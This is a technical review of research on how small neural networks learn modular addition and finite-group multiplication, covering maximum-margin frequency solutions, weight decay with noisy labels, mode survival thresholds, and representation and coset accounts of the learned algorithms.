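The race explains how a wide network can end up with every frequency by chance. Morwani and colleagues reached the same set of frequencies without following training, by finding the solution with the largest margin for a given weight norm. Their squaring network has separate weights for the two inputs. To calculate the norm, called L2,3, they take the square root of each neuron's summed squared weights, cube the results, add them up and take the cube root of the total.

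The closest wrong answer can change from one pair of inputs to another, which makes the margin hard to maximise directly. Morwani and colleagues instead compared the correct answer's score with the average score of all the wrong answers. This gap is a sum over neurons, so they could look for the best single neuron. It uses one frequency, its three lists of weights have equal size, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. They then combined such neurons so that all the wrong answers had the same score. The closest wrong answer's score then equals the average, so the solution also maximises the true margin.

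We can recover the size of the maximum margin from this description. When the L2,3 norm is 1, the best neurons produce cosine waves with a total amplitude of

½·(2/(3p))^(3/2),

however many neurons or frequencies share it. With all frequencies in equal shares, the margin is p/(p − 1) times the total amplitude, which is the 1.045 found earlier for p = 23. Multiplying the two gives √(2/27)/(√p·(p − 1)), the value in the theorem. No other mixture makes all the wrong answers tie, so every frequency must be present, and all must have the same total amplitude.

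A network can answer correctly without using frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also constructed one that stores the addition table with two neurons for each pair of inputs. It gets every answer right, but its weights are spread over the whole frequency spectrum. For p = 71 it needs 10,082 neurons, and even when its weights are optimally balanced, its margin is about one-sixth of the largest possible at the same L2,3 norm.

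Morwani and colleagues tested the theory at p = 71 with 500 neurons, trained on the complete table for 40,000 steps. A quadratic network with a weak L2,3 penalty came close to the predicted margin, and its neurons were almost perfectly concentrated on single frequencies. In a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, the strongest frequency held about 90% of a typical neuron's power. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. He and colleagues saw similar impurities in ReLU neurons. When they started the neurons with a single frequency, small amounts of its multiples appeared during training.

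### How many neurons every frequency needs

The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is eight for each frequency. Trigonometry splits cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) into four products, each containing one wave in a, one in b and one in c. A squaring network can multiply two waves x and y with two neurons, using the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², so the four products take eight neurons.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. For k inputs (k here is the number of inputs, not a frequency), each neuron raises its combined input to the power k, and the norm adds up the neurons' sizes to the power k + 1. They proved that the maximum-margin network uses every frequency if it has at least

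2^(2k−1)·(p − 1)/2

neurons. For two inputs this is again 4(p − 1). Each frequency needs 32 neurons for three inputs, 128 for four and 512 for five, because the number of products and the number of neurons per product both double with every added input.

Li and colleagues trained a network with exactly this width on sums of four numbers modulo 47, using half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. It had 2,944 neurons, 128 for each of the 23 frequencies. All 23 frequencies appeared in the trained network, again in almost equal shares, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. Runs on sums of three and five numbers gave similar results.

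This width is sufficient, but Li and colleagues say that their bound may not be the tightest possible, so a narrower network may still keep every frequency. The figure of eight neurons per frequency is also specific to one construction. With shared input weights, as in the network of He and colleagues, three squaring neurons per frequency can cancel the phase-dependent terms, though the false peaks remain.

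### Why the norm matters

Unlike an L2,3 penalty, an ordinary L2 penalty favours concentrating strength in fewer squaring neurons. We can calculate the size of this effect.

Take a squaring neuron with input size α, output size β and strength s = α²β. Leaving out a constant factor, its L2 penalty is α² + β². For a given strength, this is smallest when α² = 2β², and the penalty is then

3·(s/2)^(2/3).

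Dividing the strength equally among eight neurons doubles the total L2 penalty, because each neuron's penalty is still a quarter of the original. The total L2,3 penalty stays the same.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the smallest L2 penalty for a neuron is proportional to its strength αβ, as it is for a mode in a two-layer linear network. Dividing that strength among several neurons therefore doesn't change the smallest total penalty.

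| Neurons sharing a fixed total strength | Squaring neurons, L2 | Squaring neurons, L2,3 | ReLU neurons, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation agrees with the papers where they overlap. In the equations of He and colleagues, α² − 2β² stays constant, so as a neuron grows, its sizes approach the ratio with the lowest penalty. The network of Morwani and colleagues has two lists of input weights instead of one, which changes the smallest penalty to 3·s^(2/3) but leaves the doubling unchanged. They say they matched the exponent of the norm to the way the output scales because any other exponent would stop them from distributing strength freely among neurons. Their proof relies on this freedom to make all the wrong answers tie.

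The number of frequencies depends on how many neurons the solution needs. A single neuron cannot represent a frequency properly because it takes several neurons to cancel the unwanted terms, so the L2 penalty cannot concentrate all of a frequency's strength in one neuron. But if every frequency needs the same number of neurons, a solution with fewer frequencies needs fewer neurons, and each can be larger. The L2 penalty then has the same effect as in a network with three weight matrices, where frequencies 1, 5 and 8 reach a given margin at p = 23 with a penalty about 10% lower than all eleven.

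Under ordinary weight decay, squaring networks might therefore settle on a handful of frequencies, while two-layer ReLU networks should still favour the full set. The ReLU runs fit this prediction, but Morwani and colleagues did not report a squaring network trained with an L2 penalty, so the prediction for squaring networks rests only on calculation. A 10% difference is also small enough for the random initialisation to outweigh it. If early training has already given every frequency its own group of neurons, weight decay would have to dismantle whole groups to reach the solution with the slightly smaller penalty.

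## Training with wrong labels, where weight decay sets a survival threshold

In He and colleagues' grokking run, weight decay pruned weak frequencies from neurons that had already memorised the training pairs. When every label is correct, memorised answers and the frequency solution agree on those pairs, so it is hard to tell which one produces an answer. Wrong labels make it possible to tell, because the frequency solution always gives the true sum and a network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising it.

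Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network with 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 97. They trained on 10% to 90% of the addition table and gave random labels to 0% to 90% of the training pairs. The network has separate weights for its two inputs. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* points out that a network with shared input weights cannot memorise different random labels for 9 + 17 and 17 + 9.

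Each run took 2,000 steps with AdamW, a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01. Weight decay values of 5, 15 and 20 removed 5%, 15% and 20% of every weight per step, far more than the 0.1% in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. With no gradient from the loss, a weight would halve in about 14, 4 or 3 steps, respectively.

### From memorised labels to corrected ones

The clearest comparison uses half of the table, about 4,700 pairs, with random labels on 35% of them. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. With a decay of 5, it memorised only some of the wrong labels. With a decay of 15, it memorised none and predicted the true sums, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its test accuracy was 100%. With a decay of 20, its accuracy was at chance level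 on both sets.

Doshi and colleagues use the word inversion for a test accuracy above the training accuracy. They sorted their runs into phases, which have these boundaries when 35% of the labels are wrong:

| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Decay in this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | 0 |
| Partial inversion | 90% or more | 70% to 90% | 5 |
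| Full inversion | 90% or more | below 70% | 15 |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | 20 |
| Memorisation | below 90% | 90% or more | none |

Memorisation occurs when the training set is very small or has very many wrong labels, and weight decay narrows the range of conditions under which it occurs. The boundary is 105% minus the share of wrong labels, which gives 70% when 35% of the labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels or fewer are wrong, the scheme cannot identify full inversion, because a network that memorises none of the wrong labels still has a training accuracy of at least 90% and is classed as coexistence.

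The output scores change gradually from phase to phase. On a mislabelled pair, the true sum and the wrong label stand out from the other answers. The wrong label scores higher without weight decay, the two score similarly at a decay of 5, and the wrong label scores very low at 15. Networks with plenty of training data reached partial inversion even at zero decay, so some correction happens without explicit regularisation.

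Regularised networks typically fitted the wrong labels at first, reaching high training and test accuracy. Training accuracy later dropped suddenly as they lost the memorised labels.

In the forgetting phase, the network also generalised first, but its weights then kept shrinking until it lost that solution too. Doshi and colleagues saw this only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and not in ReLU networks. Their tentative explanation is that the gradient in a squaring network depends on products of weights, so it weakens as the weights shrink. Plain gradient descent would settle where the gradient balances the decay, but adaptive optimisers can fail to settle there.

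### Removing neurons one at a time

To locate the memorised labels, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron was. They took the Fourier transforms of its weights and calculated the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the components' magnitudes divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1/p if all components are equally strong, and it rises as a single frequency becomes dominant.

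Without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and one not. The periodic group was larger at a decay of 5, and at 15 hardly any neurons remained outside it. The paper describes this as weight decay converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. However, it compares separately trained networks, so it does not show individual neurons changing roles.

Ablation confirmed that the periodic neurons support generalisation and the less periodic ones memorise the wrong labels. In the network without decay, removing neurons in order from least to most periodic lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen and correctly labelled pairs stayed high. Removing them in the opposite order lowered accuracy on unseen pairs but left the wrong labels memorised. In the network with a weight decay of 5, removing periodic neurons improved accuracy on the wrong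 labels, because the memorising neurons then had more influence on the scores.

The division is less clean when we measure loss instead of accuracy. With little or no weight decay, the non-periodic neurons also help cancel the unwanted terms that squaring produces. Removing these neurons lowers the test loss by removing memorised labels, but raises it by removing some of the cancellation. The second effect barely changes accuracy.

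### Dropout, normalisation and small batches

Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. In the squaring network, it had much the same effect as weight decay, leaving more periodic neurons and fewer memorised labels. Doshi and colleagues' explanation is that a wide network can have several neurons for each frequency, so the frequency solution tolerates missing neurons better than memorised answers do. Very high dropout reduced the network's capacity so much that it could neither memorise all the labels nor generalise, a phase they call confusion.

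Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output using its average and spread over the current batch, then multiplies it by a trainable factor. Here the number of non-periodic neurons stayed similar, but their factors were smaller, so they contributed less to the scores. A count based on the input and output weights alone would not show this change.

Smaller batches also made the networks ignore more wrong labels, even without an explicit regulariser. This implicit regularisation comes from the random choice of examples at each step. Layer normalisation, which rescales across neurons instead of across the batch, also increased inversion, but its effect was not specific to the non-periodic neurons.

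Weight decay was the most widely effective method. In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, only weight decay produced full inversion. Dropout mostly led to confusion, and batch normalisation to coexistence.

### Four weight decays with 10% wrong labels

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports a similar sequence for a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and p = 113. The training set covered 80% of the table, and 10% of the training labels were random. The neurons used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the optimiser was Adam with an L2 penalty.

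| Decay λ | Correctly labelled pairs | Wrong labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | high accuracy |
| 0.001 | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

Without weight decay, this network failed to generalise, whereas the squaring network of Doshi and colleagues succeeded. The loss function may explain the difference, because this network used cross-entropy. When Doshi and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, they needed much more regularisation and found inversion only in a narrow range of weight decay values.

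During training with weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero and a few grew. Each neuron that grew had one dominant frequency, and the gradient that enlarged it came mainly from correctly labelled pairs.

### The threshold λ/C

To explain why only some neurons grow, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* follows one frequency in one neuron. The frequency appears in the weights for the first input, the weights for the second input and the output weights, with strengths u, v and w. If the phases match and the weights are small, the loss gradient on each strength is proportional to the product of the other two:

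du/dt = Cvw − λu, dv/dt = Cuw − λv and dw/dt = Cuv − λw.

The constant C is the same for every frequency. If all three strengths start at the same value x, they stay equal, and

dx/dt = Cx² − λx = x(Cx − λ).

The loss makes the mode grow in proportion to x², while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to x. Growth therefore exceeds decay only when x is above λ/C, so the mode survives only if it starts above this threshold.

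With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1. A mode that starts at 0.12 initially grows at the rate 0.0144 − 0.012 = 0.0024, while one that starts at 0.08 changes at the rate 0.0064 − 0.008 = −0.0016. The gap then widens:

| Start | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.138 | 0.183 | 0.395 |
| 0.08 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.047 |

The equation makes the first mode infinitely large at about t = 18, but in a real network the gradient fades before then.

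Without weight decay, both modes would reach infinity at t = 1/(Cx₀), where x₀ is the starting size. That is 8.3 for the first mode and 12.5 for the second. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows that weight decay has the same effect as replacing t with a slower time variable that approaches 1/λ but never passes it. Here 1/λ is 10, so the slower time passes 8.3 but never gets to 12.5, and only the first mode reaches infinity.

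The same argument applies to modes whose phases do not yet match. If the mismatch is 90° and the three strengths are equal, solving the equations gives a threshold about 21% higher, so the mode that starts at 0.12 would narrowly fail to survive.

Wrong labels also raise the threshold. If a share α of the labels is random, the average gradient behind the frequency solution is multiplied by 1 − α, and the threshold becomes λ/((1 − α)C). In the example, it rises from 0.1 to 0.111 with 10% wrong labels and to 0.154 with 35%, so the mode at 0.12 survives at 10% but not at 35%. Consistent with this, Swaroop and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* both find that networks trained with more wrong labels have fewer strongly periodic neurons.

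### The data or the initial weights

In a two-layer linear network, the data determine which modes survive, because a mode grows from any positive starting value if its target strength σ is above λ. In a three-layer linear network, survival also depends on the starting weights. When the weights are small, the equation above applies with σ in place of C, because in both cases a mode is a product of three weights. In modular addition, every frequency is equally useful, so C is the same for all of them, and which ones survive depends only on their starting sizes and phases.

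For ReLU neurons, the same reasoning gives a condition that does not depend on the starting size, because once the phases match, a neuron's output grows with a product of only two weights. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derives a related limit for two-layer ReLU networks trained on correct labels with a squared-error loss. In its simplified equations, a useful mode approaches a final strength that does not depend on where it starts. Stronger weight decay lowers this final strength, and generalisation fails once it is too low for the network to rank the right answers first on unseen pairs.

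### How far the threshold applies

The derivation assumes small weights, early training, very small gradient steps and neurons that evolve independently. It also depends on the curvature of the activation function at zero. The square and GELU are curved there, while tanh is not, and tanh networks generalised poorly in the experiments. The derivation does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, although ReLU networks responded similarly to weight decay.

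The optimiser also affects the threshold. Adam rescales the L2 penalty and the loss gradient together, so the larger of the two still determines whether a weight grows. AdamW rescales only the loss gradient, so the threshold is no longer λ/C.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tested the theory directly, with p = 7 and 50 neurons, by comparing the simplified equations with ordinary gradient descent from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of these it was the one the equations predicted. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, since only three frequencies were available. However, the weight decay was so weak that λ/C was about 1/60 of the typical starting amplitude. The test therefore supports the account of which frequency becomes dominant within a neuron, but it provides little evidence about the survival threshold.

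In the main experiment the mismatch is in the opposite direction, since the formula predicts that no frequency should survive, yet the network generalises. If x is the amplitude of a cosine wave in the weights, the formula gives C ≈ 0.0035 for GELU at p = 113, and a decay of 0.0001 then puts the threshold at about 0.028. Waves in the random starting weights typically have an amplitude of only 0.004. Something outside the equation must have enlarged the weights first, and a likely candidate is the fitting of individual training pairs.

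Networks do fit individual pairs early, starting with the mislabelled ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that accuracy on wrong labels rose before accuracy on correct ones. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* attributes this to pairs that share both an input and a label, which reinforce each other. Two correctly labelled pairs with the same first number never have the same answer, but a random label can match the label of another pair that shares an input. With 10% wrong labels on the full table, a mislabelled pair shares an input and a label with about two other pairs on average, compared with 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair.

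Even where the threshold holds, it acts on a frequency within one neuron, and the network loses that frequency only if no neuron keeps it. Suppose each surviving neuron settles at random on one of the 56 frequencies available at p = 113. With about 220 survivors, one frequency would be missing on average. Weight decay could therefore eliminate almost 90% of the 2,000 neurons before the network was likely to lose a frequency.

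### Solutions hidden in networks that fail

Swaroop trained ReLU networks on 30% of the table with a weight decay of 1, and they failed on unseen pairs. He repaired them by replacing their trained weights with ideal waves. This worked both at the end of training and when training accuracy first reached 99%. At that earlier point, the original networks got at most 0.1% of unseen pairs right.

| Wrong labels | Final network | Final network, repaired | Repaired at 99% training accuracy |
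|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

Swaroop repeated the repair with the strengths and biases the networks had learned, to check whether the improvement came from giving every neuron the same strength. At 30% wrong labels, the repaired final networks still reached 95.1%, so equal strengths were not essential. At the earlier point, using the learned values lowered accuracy with correct labels from 85.2% to 55.2%, so the frequencies and phases were evidently useful before the strengths were.

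This early structure was faint. In three runs with correct labels, no neuron had yet passed the test for strong periodicity, and the average neuron was about as periodic as random weights. Only 16% of neurons had the same dominant frequency in all three lists of weights, although chance would give far less than 1%. At this stage, the repair amplified a weak tendency across many neurons rather than a finished algorithm.

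*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* provides independent evidence from ReLU networks with p = 113 and a much higher noise level, with wrong labels on 80% of the training pairs. The method keeps the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights, and deletes the rest. Unlike Swaroop's main repair, it does not change the learned strengths of the frequencies it keeps. Test accuracy became nearly perfect, while a network built from the deleted parts still reproduced most of the wrong labels.

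Removing whole neurons worked much less well. In these ReLU networks, the same neurons contribute to both the frequency solution and the memorised labels, whereas in the squaring networks of Doshi and colleagues the two were mostly in separate neurons. Replacing ReLU after training with its mirror image, which outputs zero for positive inputs, preserved or improved test accuracy and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels. This replacement reverses only the sign of ReLU's x part, so the memorised labels seem to depend on that part, while the frequency solution again relies on the |x| part.

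Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the weights. The late improvement is therefore better described as pruning than as discovery, as in the transformer's cleanup phase. With many wrong labels, a weight decay of 1 was too weak to remove the memorised answers from his networks, because those answers still lowered the training loss.

All of Swaroop's runs used weight decay from the first step, as the transformer did, so they cannot show what the networks would have learned without it. The squaring networks of Doshi and colleagues developed strongly periodic neurons with no weight decay, so that architecture can learn the frequencies from the gradient alone.

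## Other finite groups, where the number of learned representations varies

In modular addition with a prime p, all frequencies are equally useful. In other finite groups, the representations that play the role of frequencies differ in size, and some cannot solve the task alone. Experiments on these groups can therefore show whether networks learn some representations more often than others.

### Groups, representations and characters

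A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements a and b into an element of the set, written ab. The rule must satisfy (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity element, which leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element a must have an inverse a⁻¹ that combines with it to give the identity. The whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p, with 0 as the identity. The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. In this second group, ab and ba can differ.

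A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The group of six rearrangements of three objects has three irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every rearrangement, so it carries no information. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation treats the objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle and assigns each rearrangement the 2 × 2 matrix of the matching rotation or reflection.

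The character of an element is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix.

| Rearrangement | How many | Sign character | Standard character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three objects move round | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Two objects swap | 3 | −1 | 0 |

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda) describes how a network can combine group elements using characters. The network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the character of abc⁻¹. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, where every character has its largest value.

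With the standard representation, the right answer scores 2 and the five wrong ones score 0 or −1. With the sign representation, the right answer ties with two wrong ones. A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each element, and one faithful representation is enough to solve the task.

An unfaithful representation can still widen the margin. With both characters scaled to a maximum of 1, the standard representation alone gives a margin of 1. If a fifth of the amplitude moves to the sign representation, all five wrong answers score −0.2 and the margin rises to 1.2.

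The frequencies of modular addition are a special case. Frequency k assigns to each number a the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle 2πka/p. The entries of this matrix are the cosines and sines found in trained embeddings. The character of this representation is twice the cosine of the angle, and abc⁻¹ becomes a + b − c, so the score for c is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

### Two of six representations for permutations of five objects

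The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅. It has six nontrivial irreducible representations: the sign, the four-dimensional standard representation, the standard multiplied by the sign ("standard-sign"), two with five dimensions and one with six. All except the sign are faithful.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 steps, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They measured the similarity between the network's output scores and each character over all inputs and candidate answers. The similarity was 0.509 for the sign, 0.767 for the standard representation and zero for the other four. Together, the sign and standard characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only the part of the scores explained by these two characters lowered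 the test loss by 70%.

Both representations meet the working definition of a fully learned mode. Together they make up almost all of the two embeddings and 94% of the output matrix, and removing either one raises the loss. Removing the sign representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to only 0.0006, while removing the standard representation raised it to 7.23, which is worse than the 4.79 for random guessing.

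The margins are consistent with this. The standard representation alone gives a margin of 0.5, because an answer one swap away from the right one scores half as much as it does. The sign representation assigns those answers its lowest score, so giving it a ninth of the amplitude raises the margin to 0.67.

The network learned the sign representation at around step 250 and the standard one at around step 50,000. The sign is a single number, and four ReLU neurons can multiply the signs of two inputs exactly. In the trained network, 7 neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation and 2 were always off.

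In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) saw the same delay in 20 networks trained on S₅. At step 10,000, the sign representation accounted for 96% of the part of the output that follows the group's structure. Since the sign leaves 60 candidates tied, a network that relies on it alone can get at most one answer in 60 right. The networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise. The median fell to 150 steps when Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to a single faithful four-dimensional representation.

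### Counts across seeds, groups and architectures

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 50 random seeds. Most networks learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The next table lists some properties of each representation and how often the networks learned it. A representation of dimension d has d² matrix entries, so it takes up d² of the 120 possible directions in the embedding. A random embedding has about d²/120 of its strength in those directions.

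| Representation of S₅ | Directions | Initial share | Margin on its own | How often learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0.8% | 0 | often |
| Standard | 16 | 13% | 0.50 | often |
| Standard-sign | 16 | 13% | 0.75 | less often |
| Five-dimensional (each) | 25 | 21% | 0.80 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 36 | 30% | 0.83 | never |

These margins are calculated at a fixed amplitude, with the correct answer scoring 1. Faithful representations with larger margins did not appear more often, and the one with the largest margin never appeared. A large initial share also does not predict survival when the representations differ in size. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks did not learn only the smallest faithful representations, contrary to their expectation.

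They also trained networks on six other groups, with four seeds for each architecture. The architectures were the multilayer perceptron (MLP) described above and the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. The table gives the number of representations learned in each run, counted from the published lists.

| Group | Available | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
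| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | 13, 11, 15, 10 | 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 59 | 12, 12, 11, 12 | 5, 4, 4, 3 |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 30 | 12, 10, 11, 9 | 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 31 | 12, 15, 11, 11 | 9, 4, 4, 3 |
| Permutations of five objects | 6 | 4, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Permutations of six objects | 10 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |

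These counts include any representation whose similarity to the output scores exceeds 0.005, which is 0.0025% of the variance. This threshold is lenient, so some of the MLPs' representations may be too weak to matter. The same threshold applied to both architectures, so it does not by itself explain why the transformers have fewer. The transformer with nine representations is an exception, and it had not fully generalised. Its test loss was 0.065, thousands of times higher than in the other three runs on that group.

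Two transformers ended up with a single representation, which almost never happens in modular addition. This may be because one representation gives a much larger margin in these groups than one frequency does in modular addition. The remaining representation has a margin of 0.75 on its own for even permutations of five objects and at least 0.4 for permutations of six objects, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency at p = 113.

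Comparing the number of learned representations between groups can mislead, because representations differ in size. The network that learned four representations of S₅ uses 58 directions, while the network that learned 15 frequencies for addition modulo 113 uses 30.

### Why transformers learn fewer

The transformers learned fewer representations than the MLPs, although they have more parameters. For addition modulo 113, the transformer has about 226,000 weights and the MLP about 138,000. Chughtai and colleagues reported the difference in the number of representations but did not explain it.

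Two results from modular addition suggest width and depth as possible causes. McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies in networks with more hidden neurons or more layers. The transformer has 512 hidden neurons, compared with 128 in the MLP, and its longest path from input to output passes through six weight matrices rather than three. The s^(2/L) penalty would therefore favour fewer modes in the transformer, although this ignores its shortcut connections, which let information skip layers. Width may not explain the difference on S₅, because Chughtai and colleagues varied the MLP's hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons on that group and saw no noticeable effect on which representations it learned.

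The architecture used by Chughtai and colleagues multiplies an embedding matrix by another weight matrix with no activation function in between. They conjectured that this implicitly regularises the network towards low rank, which may encourage it to learn only a few representations. They did not test this by changing the architecture.

Weight decay also gives this product an *explicit* preference for low rank, as it does in a two-layer linear network. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this for a closely related network in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, showing that the smallest total weight depends on the nuclear norm of the combined embedding and hidden layer. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but the preference may come from weight decay rather than implicit regularisation.

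Like Nanda and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues credited weight decay with driving the move from memorised answers to the general solution, and they found that networks grok with dropout too. The number of representations in the table varies between seeds even though every run used the same weight decay. The runs therefore cannot show how the strength of the decay affects that number.

Jeong and colleagues varied the weight decay and the gradient noise, and the time to generalise ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, with most of the variation due to the decay. When they confined the embeddings to the right representation, the network generalised quickly even without weight decay. This is some evidence that decay matters mainly because it helps the embedding concentrate on a useful representation. They did not count how many representations remained at each setting.

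Chughtai and colleagues also saw some S₅ networks with small hidden layers lose the sign representation late in training while learning a larger one, so networks do not always keep a representation that helps early on.

### Two equally small candidates

The standard and standard-sign representations are the two smallest faithful representations of S₅. Jeong and colleagues found that the same one won in all 20 of their ordinary runs, even when the other was stronger in the initial embedding. From their description, the winner appears to be the standard representation.

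A small change to the initial weights could reverse the usual outcome. A random embedding has about 13% of its strength in each candidate. When Jeong and colleagues raised the share of the candidate that usually loses to 15%, it won 3 of 10 runs, and at 18% it won all 10. As in Ding and colleagues' experiments on frequencies, a mode's initial strength affects whether it survives. Here, though, one mode normally wins even when the modes start with about the same strength, and Jeong and colleagues do not know why.

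The preference may also depend on the architecture. Of Chughtai and colleagues' four S₅ transformers, two learned the sign and standard representations, and the other two learned the sign and standard-sign representations. The margins don't explain the second combination, because adding the sign character to standard-sign lowers the margin.

### Counting cosets instead of representations

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. Their explanation relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of S₅. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that put object 5 in first place.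 The cosets of a subgroup divide the full group into parts of equal size.

Almost every neuron that Stander and colleagues examined received only a few distinct input values, and each value corresponded to one coset. In their worked example, the neuron adds one number for the first permutation and one for the second, each chosen from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two numbers cancel exactly when the product puts a particular object in a particular position. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to distinguish negative sums from zero. Together, the two neurons detect when the object is *not* in that position. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and position apply identifies the permutation.

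This changes the count but not the space the network uses. The five numbers in the example add up to zero, and any such function lies within the 16 directions of the standard representation. The 25 tests overlap because every object has exactly one position and every position holds exactly one object, so apart from a constant, only 4 × 4 = 16 of them are independent. The single representation that Chughtai and colleagues count can therefore also be described as a set of 25 coset tests.

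Stander and colleagues also found neurons that follow the cosets of a 20-element subgroup, and those neurons belong to one of the five-dimensional representations. But a function that is constant on the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, the even permutations that leave one object in place, can mix the sign, standard and standard-sign representations, so a network that used it could have one type of coset circuit and three representations.

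Chughtai and colleagues extracted the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly, which they took as evidence that the network multiplies matrices. This does not rule out the coset account, because the tests span the same 16 directions and we can recover the matrices from them with a linear map. The coset account also explains why individual neurons take so few distinct values, which does not follow from matrix multiplication alone. Jeong and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two accounts.

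### A theory for every finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of two-layer addition networks from frequencies to representations. The network has squaring neurons and separate weights for the two inputs. It trains on the complete table by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theory covers the stage in which the weights change direction but not overall size, and it does not include weight decay.

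He and colleagues proved that, from random initial weights, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (or a complex-conjugate pair). In modular addition, this means one frequency per neuron. For representations of dimension d > 1, a neuron's component is a d × d matrix, and they showed that its rank falls to one. The matrices for the two inputs and the output also align, so each is proportional to a product involving the other two. This alignment generalises the phase rule for frequencies.

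The coset neurons in the example above also have rank one, but most rank-one matrices would give many more than five distinct values. The theorem therefore does not explain why trained ReLU networks favour cosets.

The number of representations a network learns depends on how its neurons divide among them. He et al. determined this division only for Abelian groups, in which the order of combining elements does not affect the result. In these groups, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the non-trivial representations, so a wide network should learn all of them, with similar numbers of neurons for each. For groups such as S₅, the theorem guarantees that each neuron learns one representation, but not that the neurons are spread evenly across the representations.

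The MLPs in the table, trained with weight decay and a trainable embedding, differ greatly from this result. If each of their 128 neurons settled at random on one of the 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113, about 50 frequencies would appear. The trained networks kept 10 to 15. They also used ReLU neurons and only part of the addition table, so several differences from the theory could contribute, but chance alone cannot explain so few frequencies.

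### Which tables a network can complete

A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Every group's multiplication table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares do not come from groups. Gu and colleagues asked when a network that fits part of such a table must also get the rest right. They considered every solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give each training pair a margin of at least 1. These are an idealised version of the solutions that training with weight decay reaches.

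For Abelian groups, even the worst of these solutions provably answers almost all unseen pairs correctly once the group is large enough. No learning method can reliably fill in any fixed share of the missing entries in random Latin squares, so small weights lead to generalisation only if the task has enough structure.

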